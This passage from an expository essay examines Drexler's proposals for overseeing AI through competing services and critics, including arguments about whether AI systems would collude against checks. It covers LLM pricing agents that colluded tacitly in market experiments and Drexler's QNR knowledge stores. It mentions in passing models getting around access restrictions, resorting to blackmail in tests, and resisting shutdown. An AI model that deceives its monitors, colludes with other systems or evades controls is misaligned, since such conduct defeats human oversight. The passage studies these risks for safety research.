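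Making deception risky rather than infeasible may not deter a system that has much to gain from it. Suppose that when a critic exposes a deception, the developers replace the system, which loses 1 unit of value. If a successful deception would gain it 4 units, it should try only when the chance of success is above 1 in 5. If success would gain it 1,000 units, a chance of 1 in 1,000 is enough. Risk therefore deters a system with small, bounded aims much better than one that wants to control the future, which is the kind that worries Yudkowsky. Against that kind, the arrangement has to make success nearly impossible. The arrangement would at least expose most attempts, and people would learn from the first one that the system was dangerous.

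Drexler's main reply concerned the burden of proof. He quoted Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the implicit argument for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions" and that nobody had stated it explicitly enough to assess. Seven years later, Drexler still had not seen an explicit version. He presented his own position as the claim that some arrangements prevent collusion, against people who say that none can, so an example of an arrangement that would fail does not refute it. Drexler told Yudkowsky that dismissing promising approaches "calls for something like a theorem". Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof either way. He granted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones.

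Drexler is right that the belief in inevitable collusion needs an argument. But the claim that a working arrangement exists also needs support, ideally an example, and chapter 20 lists favourable conditions without giving a complete design or a test. Jermyn objected, more practically, that researchers have to choose which approaches to work on, so they need to know how likely each is to succeed, and hearing that success is possible doesn't help them much. Drexler agreed that such considerations matter, but said his approach complements work on individual systems, so researchers don't have to choose between them.

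Yudkowsky also believed people would be much safer, though still probably doomed, with one AI system that thought only about a specific engineering problem than with several systems that watched one another for deception. The watching systems would have to understand deception and minds, including the minds of people who might be deceived. This is a real drawback of Drexler's approach, and it conflicts with his earlier method of keeping a system ignorant of anything its task does not require. How serious the drawback is depends on what the systems have to examine, since checking bridge designs or software requires less knowledge of people.

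### Sellers that keep their prices high

Economists have used simulated markets to test whether AI systems can coordinate without communicating. Sellers can collude tacitly, without any agreement, if each keeps its price high because it expects the others to cut their prices if it cuts its own.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two language models in charge of competing firms. In every round, each model saw both prices and its own sales, then set a new price. The researchers told the models to maximise long-term profit, but did not suggest that they cooperate or tell them that their competitor was also a machine. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain by changing only its own price.

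The models set high prices partly to avoid a price war. The researchers reset some runs to an earlier round and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. Instructions that mentioned selling more by lowering the price led to lower prices than instructions that repeated the goal of long-term profit, although prices were above the competitive level with both. The basic result held when the firms used different pricing agents and when the researchers tested the much newer GPT-5.2.

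In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) extended the experiment to four sellers and varied which models ran them. The models came from the cheapest tiers offered by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and used as little reasoning as each provider allowed. Each market ran for 200 rounds. The sellers could not communicate, but they saw all four prices from the previous 20 rounds.

The figures for this market show why repetition matters. At the competitive price of about 1.33, each seller earns 0.08 a round. If all four charge 2.05, the price a monopolist would choose, each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 that round, a gain of 0.14. If the others respond with competitive prices, it earns 0.12 less in each later round than it did at 2.05, and after two such rounds it is worse off than if it had never cut its price.

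Lee measured collusion by how much of the possible extra profit the sellers captured, from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level. The results for markets where all four sellers used the same model were:

- Claude: 79%.
- Gemini: 72%.
- DeepSeek: 24%.
- GPT: none, because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled.

Overall, the difference in collusion between mixed and single-model markets was not statistically significant. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

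These experiments meet several of Drexler's conditions for collusion, since there are few sellers, they meet repeatedly, and every price is visible. The sellers cannot communicate freely and have little shared knowledge about who the others are. They colluded anyway, so a designer should not expect to prevent collusion by removing only one or two of the conditions. Lee's mixed markets suggest that using different models is not enough when the other conditions remain. Those models had different origins, but all had the same instructions and the same incentive to keep prices high.

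That common interest is the main difference between the sellers and a panel of critics. High prices help every seller earn the profit it was told to seek, but a critic scored on finding flaws gains nothing by staying silent. Critics would collude only if they shared a hidden aim or if their scores rewarded agreement. The experiments therefore don't test Drexler's full arrangement. A closer test would use many systems with opposed scores, in single rounds, with their choices hidden from one another.

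Related work that Lee reviews gives some support to Drexler's structural approach. In laboratory experiments with people, collusion was harder to sustain among more firms. In the German petrol market, margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. In 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues placed language models in a similar market and found that telling them not to collude did not reduce collusion, while an external enforcement mechanism did. Drexler's approach likewise changes the systems' situation and does not rely on their obedience.

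### One component with the whole problem inside it

In July 2022, Nate Soares raised an objection that would apply even if the systems never colluded. He argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that dividing AI into services fails in one of two ways. Either the systems lack the core of intelligence and cannot do anything that matters, or one of them has enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. Soares was answering an imaginary version of Drexler, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

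When someone quoted Soares's passage in a later forum discussion, Drexler apparently took it for a language model's imitation of Soares. He replied that it confused the services model with the argument about collusion. The latter argument is that collusion among superintelligent systems is fragile under conditions that are natural to create, and it does not depend on limiting the components' intelligence.

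This is a fair answer to half of the objection. A component in chapter 20 can be as intelligent as Soares fears, and Drexler already treats it as untrustworthy and relies on other components to catch its deceptions. But if those other components aren't good enough, the checks can fail without any collusion. Suppose one system is so far ahead that each critic has only a 1% chance of finding a flaw it has hidden. Ten critics will then all miss the flaw about 90% of the time, even if they are independent and honest.

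Drexler expects competent critics to be available because, as he argues in chapter 33 of the 2019 report, highly capable systems will appear alongside diverse peers of similar ability. Whoever can build one such system can usually build several. The claim about ability is plausible, but the quickest way to get a second system as capable as the first is to copy it or retrain it slightly, and critics made this way are the most likely to share its blind spots. A developer with a large lead over its competitors would have to spend time and money building rivals to its own best system by a different route before relying on that system for anything important.

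## How quasilinguistic neural representations encode and process knowledge

AI services that propose, criticise and combine results need a way to pass those results to one another. In 2019 Drexler suggested that modules that often work together could exchange embeddings instead of text. In 2021 he proposed quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs) as a medium that many systems could use to exchange and store knowledge. A QNR is a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) connected by links. Both the nodes and the links carry learned embeddings.

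Drexler set out the idea in a 175-page technical report, *QNRs*, and in a two-page prospectus. He thought machines would have to become literate to match human intellectual competence. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned from huge amounts of text and could write fluently, but their output did not add to any body of reliable knowledge. People build knowledge by reading, judging what they read and writing down what is worth keeping. Drexler wanted machines to do the same, in a language suited to them.

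### Two faults of natural language

Drexler finds natural language a poor medium for neural networks because its vocabulary is not differentiable and its syntax is impoverished.

The complaint about vocabulary concerns training. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If L is the error and w is a weight, each step replaces w with

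w − η(dL/dw),

where η is a small step size. The method works only if a small change in w makes a small change in L.

Suppose one network inspects a damaged valve and sends a message to a second network, which estimates the cost of repair. If the message is the number 0.40, and a slightly higher number would improve the estimate, gradient descent can adjust the first network to send 0.41. If the message is a word, the first network may have to choose between "worn" and "cracked", with nothing in between. A small change in its weights usually leaves the word the same, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent can't tell which way to adjust the weights, but occasionally a small change switches the word and the error changes abruptly.

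Language models can still learn to predict text by gradient descent, because they produce a probability for every possible word and those probabilities change smoothly. The difficulty arises when a model has to choose one word for another network to read. Developers can then use reinforcement learning, trying different words and rewarding those that lead to good results. A reward is much less informative than a gradient, since it shows how well a message worked but not how to adjust each number. Language models have since learned to reason at length in ordinary text this way, so the fault Drexler identified, though a real handicap, has been less of a barrier than it might have seemed in 2021.

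Syntax is a problem because a sentence has to put its words in a line. In "The valve failed because the seal overheated. It had been replaced in March," the reader has to guess whether "it" means the valve or the seal. Drexler describes people as writing sequences of tokens that represent "mouth sounds" and leaving readers to infer the structure. He also doesn't think a plain sequence of embeddings, the form that language models use internally, is a good model for a machine language.

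Drexler's remedy is to replace words with embeddings and syntax with graphs. He argues in the prospectus that this must increase what the language can express, because embeddings can stand for any word and for things no word describes, and directed graphs can represent the structure of any sentence and structures no sentence has. This is correct but does not prove much, because a large enough table of numbers can also represent anything a sentence can. Drexler acknowledges that it takes a much longer discussion to support the stronger claim that QNRs would greatly outperform natural language in practice.

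### The valve sentence as a graph

A graph for "The valve failed because the seal overheated" could have four nodes and four links:

| Node | What it represents | Links from this node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A failure | "What failed", to node 2 |
| 2 | A particular valve | None |
| 3 | An episode of overheating | "What overheated", to node 4; "caused", to node 1 |
| 4 | A particular seal | "Part of", to node 2 |

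The sentence does not state that the seal belongs to the valve, so a system that builds the graph would have to infer this, as a human reader does. If the next sentence uses "it" for the part replaced in March, the system adds a node for the replacement and links it to node 2 or node 4. The system may choose the wrong node, but it makes this choice only once, and later readers do not have to work out what "it" meant.

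So far this is an ordinary labelled graph, of a kind that AI researchers have used for decades. What makes it a QNR is that a vector takes the place of each label. In mathematical terms, there is a set of nodes V, a set of links E, and two functions

x: V → ℝᵈ and r: E → ℝᵏ,

which assign a list of d numbers to every node and a list of k numbers to every link. If both lists have 100 numbers, the valve sentence becomes 800 numbers and a record of which nodes connect. Training determines the numbers, so nobody has to decide in advance what each one means.

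A vector can carry much more information than a word. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most log₂ 50,000 bits, or about 16. A hundred numbers with 256 possible values each can convey up to 800 bits. Much of that capacity may go unused, but it allows distinctions that would take many words to express. The vector at node 1 can distinguish a slow leak, a sudden fracture and everything in between, while the sentence has only the word "failed".

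Drexler's 2022 forum post *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* illustrates this with faces. Systems that generate faces represent each one as a point in a space of roughly 100 dimensions. As the point moves, the face changes gradually in ways that are easy to see but hard to put into words. The same should be true of damage to a seal. A network could turn a photograph of the scorched rubber into an embedding and attach it to node 4, where other systems could compare it with photographs of other seals.

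Links can also carry this kind of information. Suppose the investigators are sure that the overheating and the failure both happened, but only 70% confident that the first caused the second. In English they might write "probably because", which readers will take to mean anything from 55% to 95%. In the graph, the vector on the "caused" link can record the degree of confidence, and perhaps also whether it comes from a laboratory test or a mechanic's opinion, without changing the rest of the graph.

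Nodes can also represent larger things. One embedding might summarise the whole sentence, another the accident report that contains it, and a third a body of research on seals, each linked to its parts. A system could then follow the links from a summary down to the details.

Large vectors take up a lot of storage, and Drexler suggests saving space by storing integers that refer to a fixed list of embeddings. A vector of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes 16,000 bits, whereas a position in a list of a million takes only 20. This loses some precision, because each vector has to be rounded to the nearest one on the list. It also brings back a fixed vocabulary, though one far larger than a language's and learned by the machines themselves.

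### Writing, reading and searching a store

To build a store of knowledge, or QNR corpus, a system first has to encode what it reads. A text encoder would take in a passage and produce nodes, links and their vectors. Image encoders would produce vectors in the same space, so a picture of a scorched seal would lie close to a description of one. A Google team had already combined words and pictures in this way in 2013, when it trained a network to place photographs near the embeddings of the words that described them. Drexler cited this work in his 2019 report.

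In decoding, a language model would receive part of a graph and write a sentence that expresses it. Drexler expects this translation to lose information. The 70% confidence in the cause might become "probably", and the photograph might become "badly scorched". Someone who wants more detail can ask for a longer description, but some of what the vectors hold may have no concise equivalent in words.

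Retrieval uses cosine similarity, the measure Drexler had suggested for matching tasks with services. The table shows invented embeddings for three sentences, with coordinates that stand for machinery, heat and money.

| Statement | Embedding | Similarity to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The valve failed because the seal overheated. | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 |
| Heat ruined a gasket, so it leaked. | (0.7, 0.7, 0.14) | 0.98 |
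| The bank failed because the market collapsed. | (0.1, 0.1, 0.99) | 0.14 |

The gasket sentence shares no words with the valve sentence, but its similarity score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.14 = 0.98. A search for matching words would have ranked the bank sentence higher, because it repeats four of the valve sentence's seven words, but its similarity score is only 0.14.

Expressions with different meanings can still have similar summaries. "The seal overheated because the valve failed" reverses cause and effect in the original sentence, but its summary would probably be very similar because it contains the same things and events. Drexler notes that similarity search over a whole store is badly suited to representing how parts are connected. A system could therefore use it to find a few hundred candidates, then compare their graphs link by link.

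The search can be very fast, as Alibaba's recommender had shown. RETRO, a language model that DeepMind described shortly after Drexler's report appeared, looked up passages in a store of trillions of tokens in about 10 milliseconds. With about 7 billion parameters, it performed about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. RETRO retrieved ordinary text, so its results are evidence for external stores in general but not for graphs in particular.

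Drexler thinks such stores are a better place for detailed facts than a network's weights. Researchers found that a large language model had memorised the first 824 digits of pi, and he considers it implausible that training a trillion parameters is the best way to record the 824th digit. He would leave frequently used skills and common sense in the network and put detailed knowledge in the store. A system can also add a fact to a store in one step, much as a person can remember something after reading it once, whereas training a fact into a network usually takes many small adjustments.

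All these comparisons assume that the embeddings belong to the same space. Suppose an encoder represents a statement as (1, 0), and its successor has learned the same relationships but rotated everything by 90 degrees, so the statement is now at (0, 1). The similarities between new embeddings are the same as those between the old ones. But the similarity between this statement's old and new embeddings is 0, as if they were unrelated. A store that lasts for years would have to keep the old encoder, convert its vectors or encode everything again.

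*QNR Prospects* (2022), a blogger's review of Drexler's report, describes a version of this problem. The reviewer had hoped that Wikipedia could become the standard QNR store, with a neural representation of the contents of each widely used page and volunteers adding new concepts one at a time. After some searching, the reviewer concluded that this approach would produce poorer representations and need more central management than Wikipedia usually has. The encoding of each concept depends on how the system encodes the others, so contributors can't work as independently as they do on encyclopaedia articles.

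### Combining neural and symbolic methods

Once a system has found two related statements, it has to work out whether they agree, whether one adds to the other, and what follows from both. Symbolic AI, an older tradition, had methods for this. It represents knowledge as explicit expressions, such as failed(valve), and applies exact rules to them. People can read the expressions and recombine them freely. But a rule about seals does not apply to gaskets unless someone has written down that they are alike, and there are too many such connections to write them all down. Neural networks learn the connections from examples, but hold them in a form that is hard to take apart and recombine.

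In chapter 37 of his 2019 report, Drexler had argued for combining neural networks with symbolic systems, because the networks could improve both the mechanisms of those systems and their content. One such mechanism is theorem proving, in which a program follows exact rules but wastes most of its time on useless steps. In 2016 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues trained a network to pick out the known theorems most likely to help with a new proof. The network's mistakes could not make a proof invalid, since the program still checked every step. To improve content, a system can use embeddings in place of symbols, so that "seal" and "gasket" are close together from the start.

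The reviewer reads the QNR report mainly as an elaboration of chapters 37 to 39. Chapter 38 describes dividing work among specialised systems, which then have to share knowledge. Chapter 39 describes using embeddings to find a service for a task, and QNRs extend this technique to finding knowledge. The 2021 report adds a common structure for the knowledge itself and a set of operations on it.

### Matching, merging and generalising

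Two of these operations come from logic. *Lattice Operations on Terms over Similar Signatures* (Aït-Kaci and Pasi, 2017) defines them by ordering expressions from specific to general. An expression t₁ is at least as specific as t₂, written t₁ ⪯ t₂, if filling in variables in t₂ can produce t₁. For example, failed(valve, overheating) ⪯ failed(valve, X), because replacing X with "overheating" turns the second expression into the first.

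Unification finds the most general expression that is at least as specific as both originals. For example, one report records that the valve failed but not why, written failed(valve, X), and another records that something failed through overheating, written failed(Y, overheating). Unifying them gives failed(valve, overheating). Generalisation finds the most specific expression that covers both originals. It turns failed(valve, overheating) and failed(pump, overheating) into failed(Z, overheating), a pattern that might apply to other equipment. Mathematicians write unification as t₁ ∧ t₂ and generalisation as t₁ ∨ t₂. They call an ordering a lattice if every pair of elements has both results.

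In the exact version, "seal" and "gasket" are different symbols, so two expressions that differ only in those words do not unify. Aït-Kaci and Pasi extend the operations to tolerate such mismatches when a table gives the two symbols a degree of similarity. Someone has to supply that table, whereas with embeddings the similarities come from training and can differ from one context to another.

Drexler proposes this kind of softening for QNRs. A measure of similarity replaces strict equality between symbols. A node can have a partly constrained value that becomes more precise as information comes in, whereas a variable is either empty or filled. He calls the result approximate unification on "soft semantic lattices".

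Ranges of numbers provide a simple model of how this can work. Suppose one report puts the temperature of the seal between 180 and 260 °C and the time of failure between 8:00 and 12:00. Another report puts the temperature between 220 and 300 °C and the time between 10:00 and 15:00. For two ranges [a, b] and [c, d], the operations are

[a, b] ∧ [c, d] = [max(a, c), min(b, d)],

[a, b] ∨ [c, d] = [min(a, c), max(b, d)].

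| | Temperature (°C) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 180–260 | 8:00–12:00 |
| Second report | 220–300 | 10:00–15:00 |
| Unification (∧) | 220–260 | 10:00–12:00 |
| Generalisation (∨) | 180–300 | 8:00–15:00 |

If both reports are right about the same event, unification narrows down when it happened and how hot the seal was. If their ranges do not overlap, the combined range has a lower limit above its upper limit, which reveals a contradiction to investigate. Generalisation describes what the two reports have in common, which can be used in a rule about such failures. Researchers have trained networks to represent concepts as boxes with a range in each of many dimensions, so the box for "gasket" might lie inside the box for "seal".

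To merge two QNRs, a system would first decide which nodes correspond, then combine their values and keep the links from both graphs. The matching step is risky because if the two reports are about different valves, the merged record describes an event that never happened. It also looks more precise than either source, because its temperature range is half as wide. Exact logic has this problem too when two objects have the same name, but soft matching creates more opportunities for it because the system is looking for similar objects. A careful system would therefore keep the original reports and record the merger as an inference that it can undo.

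Researchers had already experimented with several parts of this when Drexler wrote. *Learning Invariants through Soft Unification* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2019) trained a neural network to work out from examples which parts of a statement can vary. From stories about particular people and places, the network could learn that if someone went somewhere, they are there, without a programmer telling it that "someone" and "somewhere" are variables. Beta Embeddings, a 2020 method that Drexler cites, performs soft versions of "and", "or" and "not" on questions about a large graph of facts.

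Other methods fill in missing links. One of the simplest, from a 2013 paper among the references of Drexler's 2019 report, represents a relation as a step from one embedding to another, so that for a true statement

first item + relation ≈ second item.

Suppose "seal" is at (1, 2), "valve" is at (4, 1), and the relation "part of" is the step (3, −1). Adding this step to "seal" gives (4, 1), the position of "valve", which supports the link that the original sentence left unstated. Adding it to a bearing at (2, 2) gives (5, 1), so if the nearest item is a pump at (5, 1.1), the system can guess that the bearing is part of the pump. This simple version has trouble when a relation has many correct answers, because they would all have to be at the same point. Later methods, including some that Drexler cites, use more flexible transformations.

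Drexler hopes that QNRs can support both informal reasoning, which often works by rough resemblance, and formal reasoning, which works by exact rules. A QNR whose embeddings behave like sharply distinct symbols could be used in a proof, while one with vaguer embeddings could suggest an analogy. Mixing the two requires care because errors from inexact matches build up over a long chain of inference, just as errors do over a long chain of services. Exact matching avoids this problem, which is a reason to use it wherever the subject allows.

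### Training the representations

Nobody could write enough graphs by hand to train a system on them. Drexler therefore proposes to train on ordinary text, with the QNR as an intermediate stage. One network translates a passage x into a QNR, q(x), and another uses q(x) to produce a text y. Training adjusts both to reduce

L = −log p(y | q(x)),

which is small when the second network assigns a high probability to the correct text. If y is the same as x, the task is to reconstruct the original. If y is a French version of x, the task is translation.

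Using several tasks matters because a system can do well at one without learning much about meaning. A system that only had to reconstruct its input could make each node a code for one word and link the nodes in order, which would just be English in another notation. Such a code would be less useful for translation, and even less useful for answering questions or recognising paraphrases. A representation that serves all these purposes is more likely to capture what they have in common.

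Drexler also adapts the cloze test, in which pupils fill in missing words. Google's BERT learned largely by predicting hidden words from the rest of the text. Drexler would hide parts of a QNR instead. If the system hides the node for overheating in the valve graph, a network has to predict its embedding from the failure, the valve and the seal. The score can depend on the prediction's distance from the hidden embedding, so an answer close to "melted" would lose much less than one close to "voted". Hiding larger parts of a graph, such as the whole explanation of a failure, should encourage the network to learn about causes as well as which words tend to occur together.

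If a system trained this way learns the embeddings and the predictions together, it can get a perfect score by making all embeddings identical, which makes every prediction correct but meaningless. Researchers call this collapse and have several ways to prevent it. Drexler's combination of tasks would help, because a system cannot reconstruct or translate a text from embeddings that are all the same.

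Drexler suggests teaching networks to merge and generalise by adding an error term that rewards lattice structure. In any lattice, x ∨ (x ∧ y) = x. With the temperatures above, unifying the two reports gives 220–260, and generalising that with the first report gives 180–260, the first report's range. If a network computes both operations on embeddings, developers could penalise the squared distance between x ∨ (x ∧ y) and x, and do the same for the other lattice laws. The penalty would encourage consistent behaviour without anyone having to specify what any embedding means. The results could still be false if the system started from bad information.

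Drexler wants to avoid the sudden jumps that come from choosing words, but a graph can also change suddenly, because a link either exists or doesn't. One solution is to give every possible link a strength between 0 and 1 and let training adjust it gradually. The number of possible directed links between different nodes grows from 12 with four nodes to almost a million with 1,000, so a large system would have to restrict which ones it considers. Drexler observes that transformers, the networks behind GPT-3 and most other language models, already do something similar. They in effect operate on a graph in which every token connects to every other, and they compute an attention weight for each connection.

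Drexler relied on existing work for nearly every component: transformers for reading and writing text, graph neural networks for computing with nodes and links, and similarity search for retrieval. The scale did not seem prohibitive either. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion words, roughly 1% of the more than 30 trillion words that Google's translation service processed each year. Encoding that much text as graphs could take more computation per word than translating it, and comparing and merging the graphs would add to the total. But the whole process could use about 100 times as much computation per word as translation before it exceeded what Google already used for translation in a year.

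### A proposal without a system

Drexler's report is a proposal based on other people's experiments. He argues that their results fit together, but he does not describe or test a working QNR system. He used the same method in his work on nanotechnology, where he could calculate from established physics. Here, no equation predicts whether a network trained on the tasks above would produce useful graphs, or whether those graphs would justify the extra effort compared with using a larger language model and a good search engine. The success of the separate components makes the design plausible, but only an experiment could show that they work well together.

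In the 2022 post, Drexler concludes that AI systems "likely will (or readily could)" use QNRs to learn, store and reason about knowledge. He words the forecast cautiously, as he did in 2019. Because he includes "or readily could", the claim can still be true if developers choose something else.

Nobody is known to have built a system that implements the whole proposal. *QNR Prospects*, a 2022 review, suggests several possible reasons for the lack of published work. AI models had perhaps only just become good enough to build on, companies might be keeping their work secret, or early versions might need to grow before the results were worth announcing. The reviewer saw no major obstacle to building a toy version in a couple of months, but expected it mainly to reveal gaps in their own understanding. Drexler's essay *Large Knowledge Models*, updated in July 2025, still describes such a knowledge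 store as something for researchers to develop. It mentions partial precursors, including "Large Concept Models", which work with embeddings of whole sentences.

It is also unclear what would count as building a QNR. Drexler describes a broad family of designs without fixing the size of the embeddings, the types of links or the rules for combining them, and he remarks in the prospectus that QNRs are arguably already in use. One reader of the 2022 post asked for a brief mathematical definition, and doubted that Drexler had defined a syntax over embeddings that really generalises logic and natural language. A QNR could be defined as a graph with vectors attached, but that would cover almost any network of data, including a map of protein interactions in a yeast cell, which Drexler uses as an illustration. Whether such a graph is language-like would depend on how other systems write it, read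 it and reason with it, and he leaves most of that for training to determine.

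## What a shared store of machine-readable knowledge was meant to do for safety

In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler gives safety researchers two reasons to study QNRs. If future AI systems are likely to use them, researchers need to understand the problems and opportunities they will bring. If developers could use them but might not, QNRs may still be worth promoting because they could make AI safer.

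The safety argument depends on where a system keeps its knowledge. A large language model stores its knowledge in billions of weights, all mixed together. Drexler proposed keeping most knowledge in a QNR corpus outside any one model, where people and other AI systems could inspect, correct and share it. Each model would need only the skills for its own job and the ability to consult the corpus, so no single system would have to contain all the knowledge.

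### Reading what a system knows

Drexler admits that the vectors in a QNR could be opaque, but he expects the graph structure to push training towards separate units with distinct meanings. In the best case, a graph follows the meaning of ordinary sentences closely enough for a system to translate it. In other cases, people might need a diagram or a demonstration to understand an entry. In the worst case he finds plausible, they could tell that an entry is about stars rather than molecules, but not what it records about stars.

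Even in the worst case, the store would have some use. A company could check that its recipe service never opens entries about toxins, though nobody could check whether those entries were true.

The blogger who reviewed the full QNR report in 2022 expected the advantage to increase with the amount of knowledge. The reviewer thought that the difficulty of finding a particular belief in a single large network grows roughly in proportion to how much the network has learned. A corpus divides its knowledge into much smaller pieces, so the reviewer guessed that the difficulty of understanding any one concept rises at worst with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Going from a million concepts to a billion would then make each one at most 1.5 times as hard to understand (log 10⁹ / log 10⁶ = 9/6), though this helps little if the concepts are unreadable to begin with.

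Some evidence suggests that people can read vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few components of a very large learned vocabulary. In *LLMs and Beyond* (2025), Drexler writes that this method breaks each vector inside a language model into dozens of concepts. One concept responds both to unsafe code and to pictures of people bypassing security measures. That supports his claim about legibility, but it also narrows the gap between a corpus and an ordinary network, since researchers found these concepts in the latter. The corpus still has advantages, because its entries last from one task to the next and can carry links to their sources.

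A commenter on the 2022 post doubted that a legible corpus would make the whole system legible. An unrestricted network may learn strange but useful ways of representing the world. If developers then force it to record its knowledge in simple graphs that people understand, and it performs as well as before, the strange representations have probably moved into a part of the system that the developers left unrestricted. The commenter called this "conservation of computation" and expected that attempts to prevent it would become less effective as training methods became more powerful.

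Drexler replied that the objection assumes a single agent, and that "there is no 'it' in this story". Different systems would learn to drive, clean houses and manage factories, and designers could give each one enough resources for its task but not vastly more. This is a reasonable answer for small systems, because a house-cleaning network has little capacity to store a hidden theory of chemistry. But Drexler also accepted that systems that act skilfully or converse fluently would need opaque networks, so an inspector could read every entry such a system looked up without learning why it needed them.

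### A seal that was safe to 260 degrees

A single mistake can illustrate what correcting a corpus would involve. Suppose an encoder reads a manufacturer's leaflet about a material for seals and records that it is safe up to 260 °C. The figure was actually in Fahrenheit, so the true limit is about 127 °C.

The entry looks plausible by itself. A service that compares related entries might find a laboratory test in which the material cracked at 180 °C. The contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not which entry to change. If four other entries also put the limit at 260 °C, a majority vote would give the wrong answer. But their source links all lead back to the same leaflet, so they add no independent evidence. *Large Knowledge Models* recommends weighing knowledge by its origin, by consensus and especially by consilience, or agreement among independent sources. If the corpus contained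 no test of the material, the mistake might go unnoticed until a seal failed.

Once an engineer or an AI service has found the unit in the leaflet, either can mark the old entry as withdrawn and add the right limit, without retraining any model or changing other entries. Drexler considers this a major advantage over language models, because he thinks attempts to correct knowledge inside a network have had poor results.

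By then, other things may depend on the false limit:

| What relied on it | How to find it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An inference that the material suits a steam valve at 180 °C | Follow the link from the false entry | Withdraw the inference |
| A finding that heat did not cause an earlier failure | Follow the link | Reopen the investigation |
| Advice to inspect valves yearly, which also rests on repair records | Follow the link | Check whether the records are enough |
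| A small network trained on part of the corpus | Consult the training records, if there are any | Retrain it |
| Forty valves already in use | Consult the builder's records | Inspect the valves |

If a mistaken entry supports three others, and each of those supports three more, 363 entries depend on the mistake after five steps. In 1979 Jon Doyle described one method for handling such dependencies, a truth maintenance system, which is a program that records its reasons for each belief so that it can revise the belief when a reason fails. Doyle's program dealt with definite statements, but an inference in a QNR corpus might rest on a rough resemblance among fifty entries, and a system would have to recalculate the inference to find out how much any one entry mattered.

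The fourth row shows a gap in Drexler's own design. He suggests that models could absorb parts of the corpus for everyday use, but a model that has absorbed the limit no longer needs to look it up, so it will not receive the correction.

NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a program at Carnegie Mellon University, showed how such mistakes spread. In January 2010 it began reading the web and building a knowledge base from it. It learned to recognise baked goods, but then put internet cookies among them. It had read about someone deleting internet cookies, so when it read about someone deleting files, it classified files as baked goods too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, corrected the entry for cookies and restarted that part of the training. He had found the problem by looking through the category, where the word "files" was much easier to spot than a slightly misplaced vector would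 have been.

A shared store also lets one mistake reach every service at once. In 2025 Drexler expected many competing stores, some of them private, and argued that this diversity would prevent a single point of failure. He added that language models from the United States, Europe and China already give similar answers to most factual questions, because, he thought, they have learned about the same world. But they have also learned from many of the same texts, and Kim and colleagues' measurements of shared errors suggest that their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it looks. Separate stores would protect against the leaflet only if some of them did not copy it.

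### Keeping knowledge apart from action

Safety researchers call an AI system corrigible if it does not resist people's attempts to correct it. Drexler thinks an external corpus would help with this because people could revise the knowledge agents rely on without going through the agents. A robot that learns only by trial and error has to make mistakes in the world, and what it learns depends on its rewards. With a corpus, it could use the results of science, history and isolated experiments, and one revision to the corpus could reach many robots.

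This works only if agents consult the corpus and cannot rewrite the parts that constrain them. The reviewer asked what would happen when an AI became able to alter the description of its own goal. Permissions could prevent this in principle, but Anthropic's models have already found ways around access restrictions while doing ordinary work.

Correcting an agent's knowledge does not change its aims. An agent that was trying to avoid being switched off would use a corrected temperature limit just as well as one that wasn't. The corpus therefore supports only one part of corrigibility, unless it also holds the agent's goals, people can edit them, and the agent follows them.

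The shared store also conflicts with Drexler's 2015 proposal, which relied on keeping knowledge away from AI components. In a comment on the 2022 post, he says a well-developed QNR store could approximate "the whole of human and AI-learned knowledge". Any system that can search all of it can make up for knowledge missing from its own weights, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did when given the right abstracts. Developers could restrict access to dangerous entries, but safety would then depend more on those restrictions than on keeping each model small.

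### Descriptions of human values

Drexler's 2019 report had already proposed training a model on news, fiction and court records to predict what people would approve of. In 2022 he suggested that knowledge-rich systems could also represent ambiguity and disagreement in human values. Suppose two groups rate three plans for a river from 0 to 10:

| Plan | Farmers | Anglers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
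| Restore the wetlands | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Build a dam | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Do nothing | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The average ranks the wetlands above the dam but hides the dispute. A partial ordering would record that both groups prefer either plan to doing nothing, without ranking the wetlands against the dam. No single utility function can represent this ordering, because the first von Neumann–Morgenstern condition requires every pair of options to be ranked. A system that used the ordering could reject inaction and ask people to choose between the two plans.

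Drexler also expects training on human descriptions to favour "ontological alignment", meaning that the system divides the world into much the same categories people use. A system told to protect the river should then try to preserve what residents mean by the river, which is more than the water now in it.

This part of the argument affected the reviewer most. The reviewer had assumed that a new AI would understand the world too poorly to have a goal such as doing what people want, so its developers would have to start it with some other goal and replace that goal at the right moment. A corpus built beforehand by people and specialised AI systems could supply the necessary concepts from the start. The reviewer no longer considered this approach hopeless, but was confused about whether it would work.

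Language models have since learned a great deal about human values from ordinary text. This supports Drexler's view that machines can learn such things by reading, but weakens the case that they need QNRs to do so. The models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests could presumably have predicted that people would object, so this knowledge alone is not enough to prevent harmful behavior. Drexler claims only that a good description of human values would give agents a way to assess their actions. Developers would still have to make agents act on those assessments.

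### Competing with general models

The reviewer read the QNR report as describing how services could stay competitive once AI exceeded human ability. Ngo had argued that one general system has an advantage because different tasks need much of the same knowledge. If hundreds of services could consult one corpus, each could use that knowledge without containing it.

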